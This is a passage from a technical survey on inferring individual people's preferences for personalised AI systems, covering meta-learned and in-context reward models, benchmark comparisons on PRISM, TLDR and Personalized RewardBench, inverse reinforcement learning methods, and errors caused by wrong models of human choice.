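The shared starting model fits people with unusual tastes less well, so it needs more of their answers to adjust to them. To help them, Cai and colleagues give more weight in the outer loop to users whose answers the adjusted model predicts badly. This raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users on PRISM by less than one percentage point. The extra weight may also go to people who answer carelessly, because inconsistent answers are hard to predict too.

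The common starting point mattered more. When Cai and colleagues removed meta-learning and trained each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell from about 64.8% to 63.1%, below the 64.4% of a pooled model. Going from one basic function to two helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Either these users differ in very few ways, or they gave too few answers for the method to find more.

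### Past answers in the prompt

A language model can also serve as a personal reward model without fitting if developers put the person's past comparisons in its prompt, each marked with the option the person chose. This approach, called *in-context learning*, relies on the model to infer the person's tastes from the examples and apply them to a new pair. It can start from a single answer, and the history can grow until it exceeds the prompt's length limit or takes too much compute to process.

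*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested that assumption by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples. The altered history described a person with the opposite tastes, so the predictions should have reversed, but only 14% of the initially correct ones changed.

On one set of simulated users, adding the examples raised the models' accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but the same kind of model reached only 53% on new pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as the topics of a person's earlier questions, that don't carry over to new cases. They used small models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may use such histories better.

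Their alternative, *test-time training*, writes the past comparisons into the model's weights by making a small change to some of the weight matrices for each comparison. The model then gives higher scores to texts whose internal representation resembles that of the chosen option and lower scores to texts that resemble the rejected one. In a simplified version of the network, swapping the chosen and rejected labels in every comparison exactly reverses the correction. In the full networks, swapping them changed 78% of the initially correct predictions.

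The correction comes entirely from the person's own answers, so it should suit an unusual person better than a fixed set of clusters would. It still depends on representations that the model learned from other people. If a new text resembles nothing in the person's history, the correction is close to zero and the text gets roughly the shared model's score.

Other methods first condense a person's past choices. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a separate network to predict a new choice from numerical summaries of earlier ones. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to write a description of the person based on those choices, which it adds to the prompt.

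### How much better than a pooled model?

Two datasets of real people's comparisons allow a direct check. In PRISM, people held conversations with language models and indicated which replies they preferred. Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 users, with about six conversations each. In Reddit TLDR, people chose between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Only 40 users remained after filtering, but each had compared about 3,750 pairs.

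Cai and colleagues trained on half of the users and treated the other half as newcomers. They split each user's data into one part for training or adapting the model and another for testing it. For the summaries, they used at most 100 or 150 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each newcomer. They repeated everything on 20 random splits. Lee and colleagues ran similar tests with a different, smaller language model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each model scored the person's chosen option higher. The TLDR columns are for 150 comparisons per training user.

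| Method | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | TLDR, Cai and colleagues | PRISM, Lee and colleagues | TLDR, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 64.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.6 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| PAL | 61.5 | 66.5 | 60.8 | 61.2 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.6 | – | – |
| SynthesizeMe | 64.4 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Meta-learning | 64.9 | 69.3 | – | – |
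| VRF | – | – | 61.8 | 62.9 |

The best personal models were between 0.5 and 2 percentage points more accurate than the pooled one, and several others were less accurate. Cai and colleagues report a higher score for meta-learning, 65.3% on PRISM, but that version starts from a newer pretrained reward model than the pooled baseline, so part of the gain may come from that model.

In both comparisons, the researchers' own method wins. The order of the older methods also differs, since PAL beats the pooled model in Lee and colleagues' tests but loses to it in Cai and colleagues'. On PRISM, the two pooled models differ by 4.3 points, more than any personalisation method gained, so the choice of language model probably matters more than the personalisation method.

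Results for simulated users are very different. On a dataset of simulated users who judge answers by different qualities, Wang and colleagues' pooled model scored 50%, in-context learning 53%, meta-learning 70% and test-time training 75%. These users apply their criteria consistently, and their disagreements seem to cancel out almost completely in the pooled data. Real people agree with each other more and contradict themselves. The results also depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. On the PersonalLLM benchmark, the pooled model scored at least 90% in Lee and colleagues' tests but about 50% in Wang and colleagues'.

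Nobody knows how high a model could score on PRISM. If people would repeat only 70% of their own choices, a model at 65% would already be close to the limit. If they would repeat 90%, the personal methods are missing most of what they could learn. Asking some participants the same questions twice would show where the limit is.

Average accuracy can also hide people whom a model serves badly. With meta-learning, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users was 38%, which is worse than guessing. But some people will score badly by chance when the test is short. If each person had ten test pairs and the model were 65% accurate for everybody, the bottom tenth would still average about 37%. To find out whether a model fails certain people, developers would have to identify those people from one set of their answers and test the model on another.

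#### Personalized RewardBench

A third test separates two skills that the accuracy figures combine: working out what a person wants and judging whether an answer provides it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one meant to satisfy the list and one meant not to. Human raters found both kinds of answer generally accurate, relevant and helpful, but they scored the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's wishes and the second about 1.5.

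Without information about the person, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, preferred the right answer on 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the subject. With the person's list of criteria in the prompt, it scored 98% to 99%. Judging answers against known criteria is therefore easy, and almost all the difficulty is in finding out each person's criteria.

When Ma and colleagues put a record of the person's earlier questions in the prompt, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separately trained model first turned the record into a list of the person's likely wishes. They also trained several reward models on other data, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that received no summary of the person scored highest in all three subject areas, at 69% to 71%.

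The benchmark has only one question per person, so it can't measure how well a method learns from someone's own comparisons. It also doesn't completely isolate personal taste. Raters scored the answers that ignored the person's wishes at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for those that followed them, and many of the wishes were things most people would like. This helps explain why models given no information about the person do much better than chance.

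### Choosing the questions

Since each person gives few answers, it pays to choose questions that reveal as much as possible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expected information from one answer about one weight is

Δ² × p × (1 − p)

where Δ is the difference in that feature between the two options and p is the probability that the person picks the first. The standard error is one over the square root of the total. For Ana's 20 questions, Δ is 1 and p is 0.75, so the total is 20 × 0.1875 = 3.75 and the standard error is 0.52, as before.

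If one answer in each pair instead gives two more reasons than the other, a person with a weight of 1.10 would pick it 90% of the time. The information per question rises to 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, and the standard error after 20 questions falls to 0.37. She would need 38 of the original questions to reach the same precision. With a difference of five reasons, her choice is so predictable that the standard error rises to 0.70. The best questions are therefore fairly easy for the person but not trivial. Developers don't know the weight in advance, so they have to start with a rough guess and adjust the questions as answers come in.

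The features also have to vary separately. If the answers with more reasons are always longer, Ana's choices reveal only the combined effect of reasons and length. The developers then need some pairs in which the shorter answer gives more reasons.

When a method borrows data from other people, questions are useful when those people disagree on them. If 90% of every cluster would pick A, Ana's answer is almost no help in identifying her cluster. Freedman used a language model and manual selection to choose questions on topics where values were likely to differ, such as marriage and religion, and leaves automatic selection to future work. But a questionnaire built only around known disagreements would include no questions about tables, so it would miss the resident with the screen reader. Including a few randomly chosen pairs gives the developers a chance to notice someone whose choices the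 model predicts badly.

### Ratings and percentages

People can also say how much they prefer an option, for instance in percentages, as in Park and colleagues' example of dishonest answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single reply of 75% and 25% gives log-odds of ln 3, or 1.10. Ana needed 20 comparisons to estimate this value roughly. If she is vague and might equally have said 70% or 80%, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.39, which is still about as precise as an estimate from 100 comparisons.

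This method assumes that the percentages people state match how often they would choose each option, which Park and colleagues don't test. Small changes in replies near 0% or 100% also change the log-odds a lot. A reply of 99% gives a log-odds of 4.6 and a reply of 99.9% gives 6.9, although few people could explain the difference between those replies.

Ratings, such as a score out of ten for each answer, are more familiar than comparisons. Developers can fit Ana's weights to her ratings by linear regression, with a constant for how generous she is. Suppose she reads 40 answers, half of which give one more reason than the other half. If she compares them in 20 pairs, the standard error of her weight on reasons is 0.52. If she rates each answer, and her ratings follow her rewards with the same amount of random noise as her choices, the standard error is about 0.41. Ratings lose this advantage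 if she rates less carefully than she compares or gives nearly everything a 7.

Some developers may prefer to turn ratings into comparisons so that they can use the methods described above. Ten rated answers to one question yield up to 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If Ana rates one answer too high by mistake, the error affects all nine pairs that include it. A standard error that treats the 45 pairs as independent will therefore be too small. People also use rating scales differently, so one resident's scores may run from 6 to 8 and another's from 1 to 10, even if they feel equally strongly about the answers.

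## Estimating each person's reward from demonstrations and observed behaviour

Comparisons and ratings take time, and few residents will answer more than a few dozen questions. But residents also make choices in their daily lives, such as which route to take to work or whether to spend Saturday at the library. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from these choices.

Suppose the town's assistant also plans trips, and Ana shares a log of hers. To run IRL on it, the developers need:

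1. Trajectories, which are sequences of the states Ana was in and the actions she took.
2. A model of the environment, covering the places she could go, where each action leads and how much she discounts later rewards.
3. A choice model that connects her reward function to her actions.
4. A set of candidate reward functions, often weighted sums of known features such as minutes of travel.

Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour needs a model of the environment, because an action may be worth taking only for what comes later. If Ana walks down a noisy street every morning, she may like noise, or the street may lead to the station. Comparisons don't need such a model, because the person can see both options in full.

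### One behaviour, many reward functions

The simplest choice model assumes that Ana always acts optimally. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Her policy π is optimal if and only if

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every other action a

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and there are usually a great many of them.

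Ana lives in a world with two places, home and the library. Each day she gets a reward for where she is, then stays or moves. Her discount factor is 0.9, so a reward tomorrow counts for 90% of the same reward today. She always heads for the library and then stays there. Her discounted rewards add up to 10 × r(library) if she starts at the library, and r(home) + 9 × r(library) if she starts at home. Her policy is optimal if the first total is at least as large as the second, which reduces to r(library) ≥ r(home). Rewards of 1 for the library and 0 for home satisfy this, as do 100 and 0, or −4 and −5. Rewards of 0 and 0 also work, because someone who doesn't care where she is has no reason to behave differently. More observations of the same behaviour would not show which of these rewards are Ana's.

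The 2000 paper picks one of these functions by linear programming. In the formulation given by Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, the method adds up, over all states, the gap in Q between the chosen action and the next best one, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. It maximises the result subject to the constraints above and a cap on the size of each reward. In the library example, the gaps add up to 1.8 × (r(library) − r(home)). With a cap of 1 and any λ below 1.8, the answer is 1 for the library and −1 for home. Ana gets these rewards whether she prefers the library strongly or only slightly. A neighbour who always stays at home gets the opposite rewards, so averaging their rewards gives both places 0, however strongly either person feels.

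Ana's behaviour also doesn't show how she would rank the places she never visits. Suppose she could go to the swimming pool, which she would quite enjoy, or to a sports hall, which she would hate. A reward function that gives the library 1 and both other places 0 still explains her behaviour perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) proves this point with a similar small example. The mistake is harmless in a system that serves only Ana, since she will go to the library anyway. But if her neighbours' wishes rule out the library, the collective policy may have to choose between the pool and the sports hall without any evidence of which she prefers.

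### What varied behaviour adds

Real people don't do the same thing every time, and the variation is informative if they choose better actions more often. One common model assumes that Ana maximises her reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy (randomness) of her choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out every reward function that leads to a given policy under this model. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as

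r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The function v can take any value at each state, which leaves one free number per state.

Suppose Ana now makes the choice that takes her to the library, or keeps her there, 80% of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, these two reward functions both predict exactly that:

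| Action | Reward if v is 0 everywhere | Reward if v is 10 at the library and 0 at home |
|---|---|---|
| Go from home to the library | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Stay at home | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Stay at the library | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Go from the library to home | −1.61 | 8.39 |

The second function makes the trip to the library look unpleasant and leaving look enjoyable. Ana still goes because being at the library leads to later rewards that make up for the trip.

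While the environment stays the same, this ambiguity doesn't change how policies rank for Ana or in any average that includes her, because changing v shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount, v at the starting state. The shift does matter under a rule that prioritises the worst-off person, because it changes how well off Ana seems to be.

Which function is correct also matters if the environment changes. Suppose the library gets so crowded that four out of five trips end with Ana back at home. She should keep trying under the first function but give up under the second. This limit is more serious than it may seem, because a collective policy changes the environment almost by design.

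### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoid having to choose between reward functions by reproducing the consequences of a person's behaviour. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and define a policy's *feature expectations* as the average discounted total of each feature it accumulates. A policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of these totals, so two policies with the same totals have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

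1. Compute Ana's average feature totals from her trajectories.
2. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its totals.
3. Find the weights under which Ana does better than every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If the margin is tiny, stop. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

A random mixture of the policies on the list then comes close to Ana's totals. The researchers also calculate how many trajectories are enough to guarantee a good result. With eight features and a discount factor of 0.9, about 9,200 trajectories guarantee, with 95% confidence, a policy that scores within 1 point of Ana's out of a possible 10. Because the guarantee covers the hardest cases, far fewer may be enough in practice.

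The weights from step 3 are a by-product and a poor basis for aggregation. Castro and colleagues ran the algorithm on a 16 × 16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, but the best route didn't reflect this. The estimated weights didn't capture the difference and varied a lot from run to run because the algorithm starts from a random policy.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also match feature totals, but they choose the least committed probability distribution over paths that does so. When each action has a certain outcome, that distribution is

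P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, w is the person's weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If only two paths are possible, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and Ana's trip is a comparison that she answered by walking.

To fit the weights, the algorithm moves them at each step in the direction of the observed feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. It stops when the observed and predicted totals agree.

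Suppose Ana has two routes to work that differ only in that one takes 2 minutes longer, and she takes the quicker one 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 1, so each extra minute lowers a route's reward by about 0.5. On the way to the station, she takes a route through the park 60% of the time, although it is 3 minutes slower. The log-odds of 0.41 must equal the value of the park minus 3 × 0.5, so the park is worth about 1.9, or nearly 4 minutes of walking. We could not have separated her taste for parks from her dislike of delay using the station trips alone. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that many weight vectors can produce the same feature totals.

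Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips not used for fitting, the most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for the predicted fastest route.

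The reward model was pooled, with one set of weights for all 25 drivers. There were about 370 usable trips per driver, probably enough to fit each driver separately and see whether their preferences differed.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep every candidate reward function and give each one a probability. They start from a prior, which describes how plausible each function is before seeing any behaviour, and assume that

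P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

Q* is the expected total reward if the person takes action a and then acts optimally under reward function R, and α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. The posterior, or updated probability, of each reward function is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each observed action under that function, then rescaled.

In the two-place world, suppose the developers consider only two possibilities and initially treat them as equally likely: the library is worth 1 more to Ana than home, or she is indifferent. With α = 1, she would choose the library from home 71% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. If she chooses the library on 8 days out of 10, the odds become about 5.6 to 1 that she prefers it. That leaves about a 15% chance that she is indifferent, which a single estimate of her reward would not show.

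A posterior over reward functions is too complicated to compute exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps through the space of reward functions and updates the optimal policy as it goes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speeds this up by sampling Q-values and computing the rewards from them, which takes much less computation than finding a new optimal policy for each reward function.

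The Bayesian framework also shows how the methods are related. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the linear program from 2000 amounts to choosing the most probable reward function under one particular prior, provided the whole policy is known and optimal. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most earlier IRL algorithms can also be described as choosing the most probable reward function. The algorithms infer different rewards for Ana largely because they use different assumptions.

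The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. Developers who plan to average people's rewards can therefore average the posterior means, but this shortcut fails for a rule that protects the worst-off person. As with comparisons, developers can't tell from behaviour whether Ana cares a lot or just chooses carefully, because doubling α and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

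The choice model also affects the estimates. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of 1/3. The Bayesian likelihood above compares actions at each junction, so it gives the separate route 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. If Ana used each route a third of the time, fitting the junction-by-junction model would wrongly imply that she dislikes the separate one. Similar errors arise when people plan badly or act from habit.

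### Several people with different rewards

Yao and colleagues call it data-inefficient to run inverse reinforcement learning separately for each person in a town, because nothing learned from one resident's trips helps to interpret another's.

In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed clustering trajectories by intention. Like the clustering of comparisons, their algorithm alternates between assigning trajectories to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward function, but it can split a trajectory between clusters. If two clusters are equally common and one of Ana's trips has a probability of 0.08 under the first cluster's reward function and 0.02 under the second's, the trip counts 80% towards the first and 20% towards the second. In 2012, Choi and Kim published a version that doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance.

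These methods were designed for a single agent with several intentions, so when many people supply the data, they still group it by intention and not by person. If Ana hurries to work on Monday and wanders through the park on Sunday, the algorithm would put the two trips in different clusters. To estimate each person's reward, developers need to assign all of a person's trips to the same cluster or estimate how often each person has each intention.

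*Hierarchical Bayesian* models share information without forcing people into groups. Like the variational methods for comparisons, they treat each person's weights as a draw from a population distribution, which they estimate along with the weights. Suppose residents' weights on parks average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Ana's own trips suggest a weight of 2 with a standard error of 1. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives a combined estimate of

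(4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 1.2

With sixteen times as many trips, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the estimate rises to 1.8. People with short logs therefore look more typical than they are, which is a problem if those who share little data also have unusual needs.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead separates learning what each value means from learning how much it matters to each agent. For each value, such as safety or speed, it uses comparisons between trajectories to train a network that scores how well a trajectory serves that value. It then runs IRL on each agent's own trajectories to infer how that agent combines the values. This resembles the shared features and personal weights used with comparisons, but the features have names that residents can discuss. The method still assumes that each agent behaves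 optimally for its own mix of values. It also assumes that everyone means the same thing by those values, though Ana may not share her neighbours' idea of a safe street.

### What a second expert or environment reveals

Researchers have also studied how much more we learn when several experts share a reward function but behave differently. Cao and colleagues show that two experts can be enough to identify that function, apart from an added constant, if they discount the future differently or act in sufficiently different environments.

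Each expert's behaviour leaves one free number per state, as in the library example. But the true reward function must explain both experts' behaviour, and if their environments differ enough, the only other reward functions that do so are versions of it with a constant added. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that developers can run before collecting any data. They stack the transition matrices for all the actions, adjusted for discounting, into one matrix. With S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1. The two-place world passes the test when the two experts have different discount factors.

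The result is most useful here when both "experts" are the same person. If Ana's log covers the months before and after a new bus line opened, the developers can use her behaviour in both periods to rule out reward functions that would fit one period alone. This works only if her tastes stayed the same and the developers know both environments. Combining Ana's log with her neighbour's would require assuming that the two want the same things, which is what the developers are trying to find out.

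Yao and colleagues study experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. They prove that if the wrong discount factors are assumed, there may be no reward function that explains every expert's behaviour, or there may be only one, and it is wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors could explain the behaviour, so the data were often enough to infer both the rewards and the discount factors.

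Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including people's actions. For example, if rain makes Ana equally miserable wherever she goes, we can't infer this from her choices.

Demonstrations from less skilled people can also help developers estimate a reward function. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) suppose that developers observe one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and know an upper limit on how much reward each weaker expert loses. In their two-state example, the best expert takes action 1 and a weaker one takes action 2, so action 1 must have the higher reward. If the weaker expert loses at most 0.1, the two rewards differ by at most 0.1. When both rewards lie between 0 and 1,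 the best expert's choice alone leaves half of all possible reward pairs, and adding the limit on the weaker expert's loss leaves 9.5% of them.

A weaker expert helps only if it does something the best expert doesn't, and it helps most when it is known to perform almost as well as the best expert. Estimating the full set of compatible rewards takes more data with several experts than with one.

Castro and colleagues need only a ranking of the demonstrators. Their method chooses weights that separate the ranks as widely as possible. On the 16 × 16 grid, it learned that even rows were better, and its policies scored at least 20% higher than those from feature matching. They also applied it to a month of weekday GPS records from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, ranking drivers by how little time they spent without a passenger. Such a ranking makes sense for taxi drivers because they all want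 passengers, but not for residents with different tastes, since Ana's detour through the park and her neighbour's commute have different aims.

### Like-minded teachers

Between identical rewards and unrelated ones lies the case where people differ only slightly from a common standard. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, give person i the weights

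wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is common to everyone and the ηᵢ are independent random noise from the same distribution. Everyone follows the best policy for their own weights, and an algorithm sees one trajectory from each person. The aim is a policy that does well by w*. To justify the assumption, the researchers cite John Rawls's comparison of morality with grammar, on which people share moral rules but apply them imperfectly.

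They ask what happens if developers skip the individual estimates, pool all the trajectories and run a feature-matching algorithm on them. Both Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL qualify. The benchmark is a *uniform mixture*, which picks one person at random and follows that person's policy throughout. A policy that closely matches the pooled feature totals earns within ε of the uniform mixture, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the trajectories are long enough and the number of people n satisfies

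n ≥ 72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

where d is the number of features. For eight features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and an error of 1 out of a possible 28, this means about 212,000 people with 43 steps each. Like the earlier bound, it is sufficient but not necessary.

This first theorem holds for any set of individual weights, however much they differ. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite rankings of A, B and C, the uniform mixture chooses A half the time and C half the time. If a single feature is 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C, then always choosing the compromise B gives the same average feature value as the mixture, so a feature-matching algorithm could return either. Noothigattu and colleagues think that IRL combines people's policies better than the mixture does, because the mixture always ends up following one individual.

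The next theorem, which depends on like-mindedness, compares the uniform mixture with the best policy. When the noise is well-behaved, the mixture's expected reward falls short by an amount that depends on the size of the noise and, in the worst case, grows in proportion to the number of features. Adding people doesn't close the gap, because some of them will always have noise that leads them to worse policies.

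The researchers tried to prove that a cleverer algorithm could close it, and found the opposite. Their counterexample has one state, three actions and two features. With suitable numbers, it looks like this:

| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reward under common weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| c | −0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

Suppose each person's weights differ from the common standard of (1, 1) by normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Action a is best by the common standard, but only people with two fairly similar weights choose it. Those with a much larger first weight choose b, and those with a much larger second weight choose c. About a third of the people choose each action, and the uniform mixture of the three earns 0.7, compared with 1 for the best policy.

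If we add features and adjust the numbers, a different set of common weights can make another action the best while people's choices still split exactly into thirds. An algorithm given only these proportions must return the same policy in every case. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are common weights under which it does no better than the uniform mixture, even when given the exact policies of infinitely many people.

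Such cases may be rare, since in randomly generated problems with one state, the best action is very likely to be the most popular one. The researchers also give an algorithm for one-state problems with known normal noise. If the features meet a further condition, it finds the best action whenever that action can be identified from the data. It does this by searching for common weights that would produce the observed shares of people choosing each action. They tested it with 500 simulated people on versions of the two-feature example, where the best action can be identified from these shares. Over most of the range they tried, the algorithm found the best action in every run, even where very few people chose that action and picking the most popular one always failed.

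That success depends entirely on the assumption that disagreement is noise. A town that used this algorithm could adopt a traffic scheme that almost nobody chose, on the grounds that residents' mistakes cancel out. If residents want different things, w* is only the average of their weights, and using it as a compromise needs to be justified.

### Comparing the types of feedback

Developers can apply the same algorithms to demonstrations and everyday behaviour, but a person giving a demonstration knows the task and is trying to show how to do it well. Everyday behaviour takes almost no extra effort to provide, but developers have to guess what the person was trying to do and which options were open. For example, Ana may have taken the bus because her bicycle was broken. Behavioural data also need cleaning. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30% of their taxi trips as too short, too circular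 or too noisy. Location logs also reveal far more about someone's private life than answers about a chatbot do.

| Feedback | Cost per person | Main assumptions | What is identifiable | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Seconds to minutes per answer, usually tens of answers | A choice model such as Bradley-Terry; the features capture what matters | Reward differences, relative to how consistently the person answers | Too few answers; people pick what looks good at a glance |
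| Ratings | Similar, with more thought per answer | A person's scores rise steadily with their rewards | Reward differences on the person's own scale; levels only if everyone uses the scale alike | People use the scale differently or give nearly everything the same score |
| Demonstrations | Minutes to hours, sometimes with special equipment | A known environment and goal; the person acts well, or errs in a known way | A set of reward functions, which shrinks with varied behaviour or environments | The data say little about options the person avoids; lack of skill looks like taste |
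| Everyday behaviour | Little extra effort, but a large loss of privacy | As for demonstrations, and developers can infer the person's goals and options | At best the same as for demonstrations | Hidden constraints, habits and changing goals look like preferences |

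## Errors that come from a wrong model of how people choose

Inferring rewards from any of these types of feedback requires a choice model, and none of the usual models describes people exactly. Collecting more answers reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to a wrong choice model.

Suppose Ana hurries through the developers' questions, clicking at random on a fifth of them and following the Bradley-Terry model on the rest. A warning that her bus is cancelled is worth 3 to her, and a shorter answer is worth 1. She picks the answer with the warning 86% of the time and the shorter answer 68% of the time, compared with 95% and 73% if she read every question. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to these rates gives rewards of 1.83 and 0.78. After 20 comparisons about warnings, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 3.1, which just includes the true value of 3. After 2,000, it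 runs from 1.7 to 2.0, so the developers are confident in an estimate that is too low.

The error also distorts the estimate of Ana's priorities, because it shrinks the larger reward more. Suppose one version of the assistant would warn her about two cancelled buses a week, and another would shorten five answers. The warnings are worth 6 to her and the shorter answers 5, but the estimates put the warnings at 3.7 and the shorter answers at 3.9.

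### Separating rewards from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that developers can't learn both the choice model and the rewards from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. Observers see only the policy, and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour they observed.

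If Ana goes to the library every day, she may like it and do what she likes best, hate it and always do what she likes least, or have no preferences and go there regardless. Observing her in new environments eases the earlier problem, that many rewards explain one behaviour, but not this one, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever she does next. Without assumptions about how she turns preferences into actions (her "planner"), some reward function that fits her behaviour will make the loss at least half the largest possible, whatever policy a system follows.

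Choosing the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour does not identify what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. One is that Ana gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and maximises her reward. A realistic explanation needs more code because it must also specify the strength of each of her biases. We can also reverse the sign of every reward in a realistic explanation and have the planner reverse it back. This adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer what Ana wants over its exact opposite.

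The point about opposites follows from a short proof, provided the programming language is reasonable. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture supported by examples. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details.

Developers therefore need some assumption about rationality that doesn't come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a minimal one would be enough, and a later theorem partly supports this. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) considered people who take every available action at least occasionally but take the best ones most often. Developers can fit the Boltzmann model, the likelihood used in Bayesian IRL, to such a person's choices even if those choices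 follow a quite different formula. With unlimited data, the inferred reward function still has the same best policies as the true one. The assumption rules out the possibility that Ana hates the library, but it fails for someone who usually gives in to a temptation they would rather resist.

Knowing a person's best policy is not enough if others rule it out, as Ana's neighbours rule out the library in the earlier example. Suppose Ana spends half her free days at the library, 30% at the sports hall because a friend insists, and 20% at the pool, which she prefers to the hall. The fitted model correctly ranks the library first but wrongly ranks the hall above the pool. Skalse and Abate prove that the right order of all policies is guaranteed only if the person actually follows the Boltzmann formula, although the developers needn't know how reliably the person chooses better options. Assuming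 that people act optimally is worse still, because that model is not robust to any misspecification.

A more detailed model of how people choose can recover more about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) used a model that allows for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. The three kinds of explanation that the model rated most probable for a person's behaviour were also the three that human observers favoured. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, with a correct model of someone's biases, their behaviour can reveal more about what they want than rational behaviour would, because people's mistakes depend on what they want. But wrongly assuming that they are rational can give worse estimates than ignoring their behaviour.

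### Two choice models that fit the same answers

Comparisons have a similar problem, even when everyone agrees that people tend to pick what they prefer. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, which we can call good, middling and bad. A person picks good over middling 70% of the time, middling over bad 80% of the time, and good over bad 90.3% of the time.

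The Bradley-Terry model fits all three rates. So does a second model, in which the probability of picking the better option starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point for each 0.01 of reward difference. Beyond a difference of 0.3, it rises about half as fast. If we set the middling outcome to 0 in both models, the rewards are:

| Outcome | Bradley-Terry | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.847 | 0.2 |
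| Middling | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | −1.386 | −0.3 |

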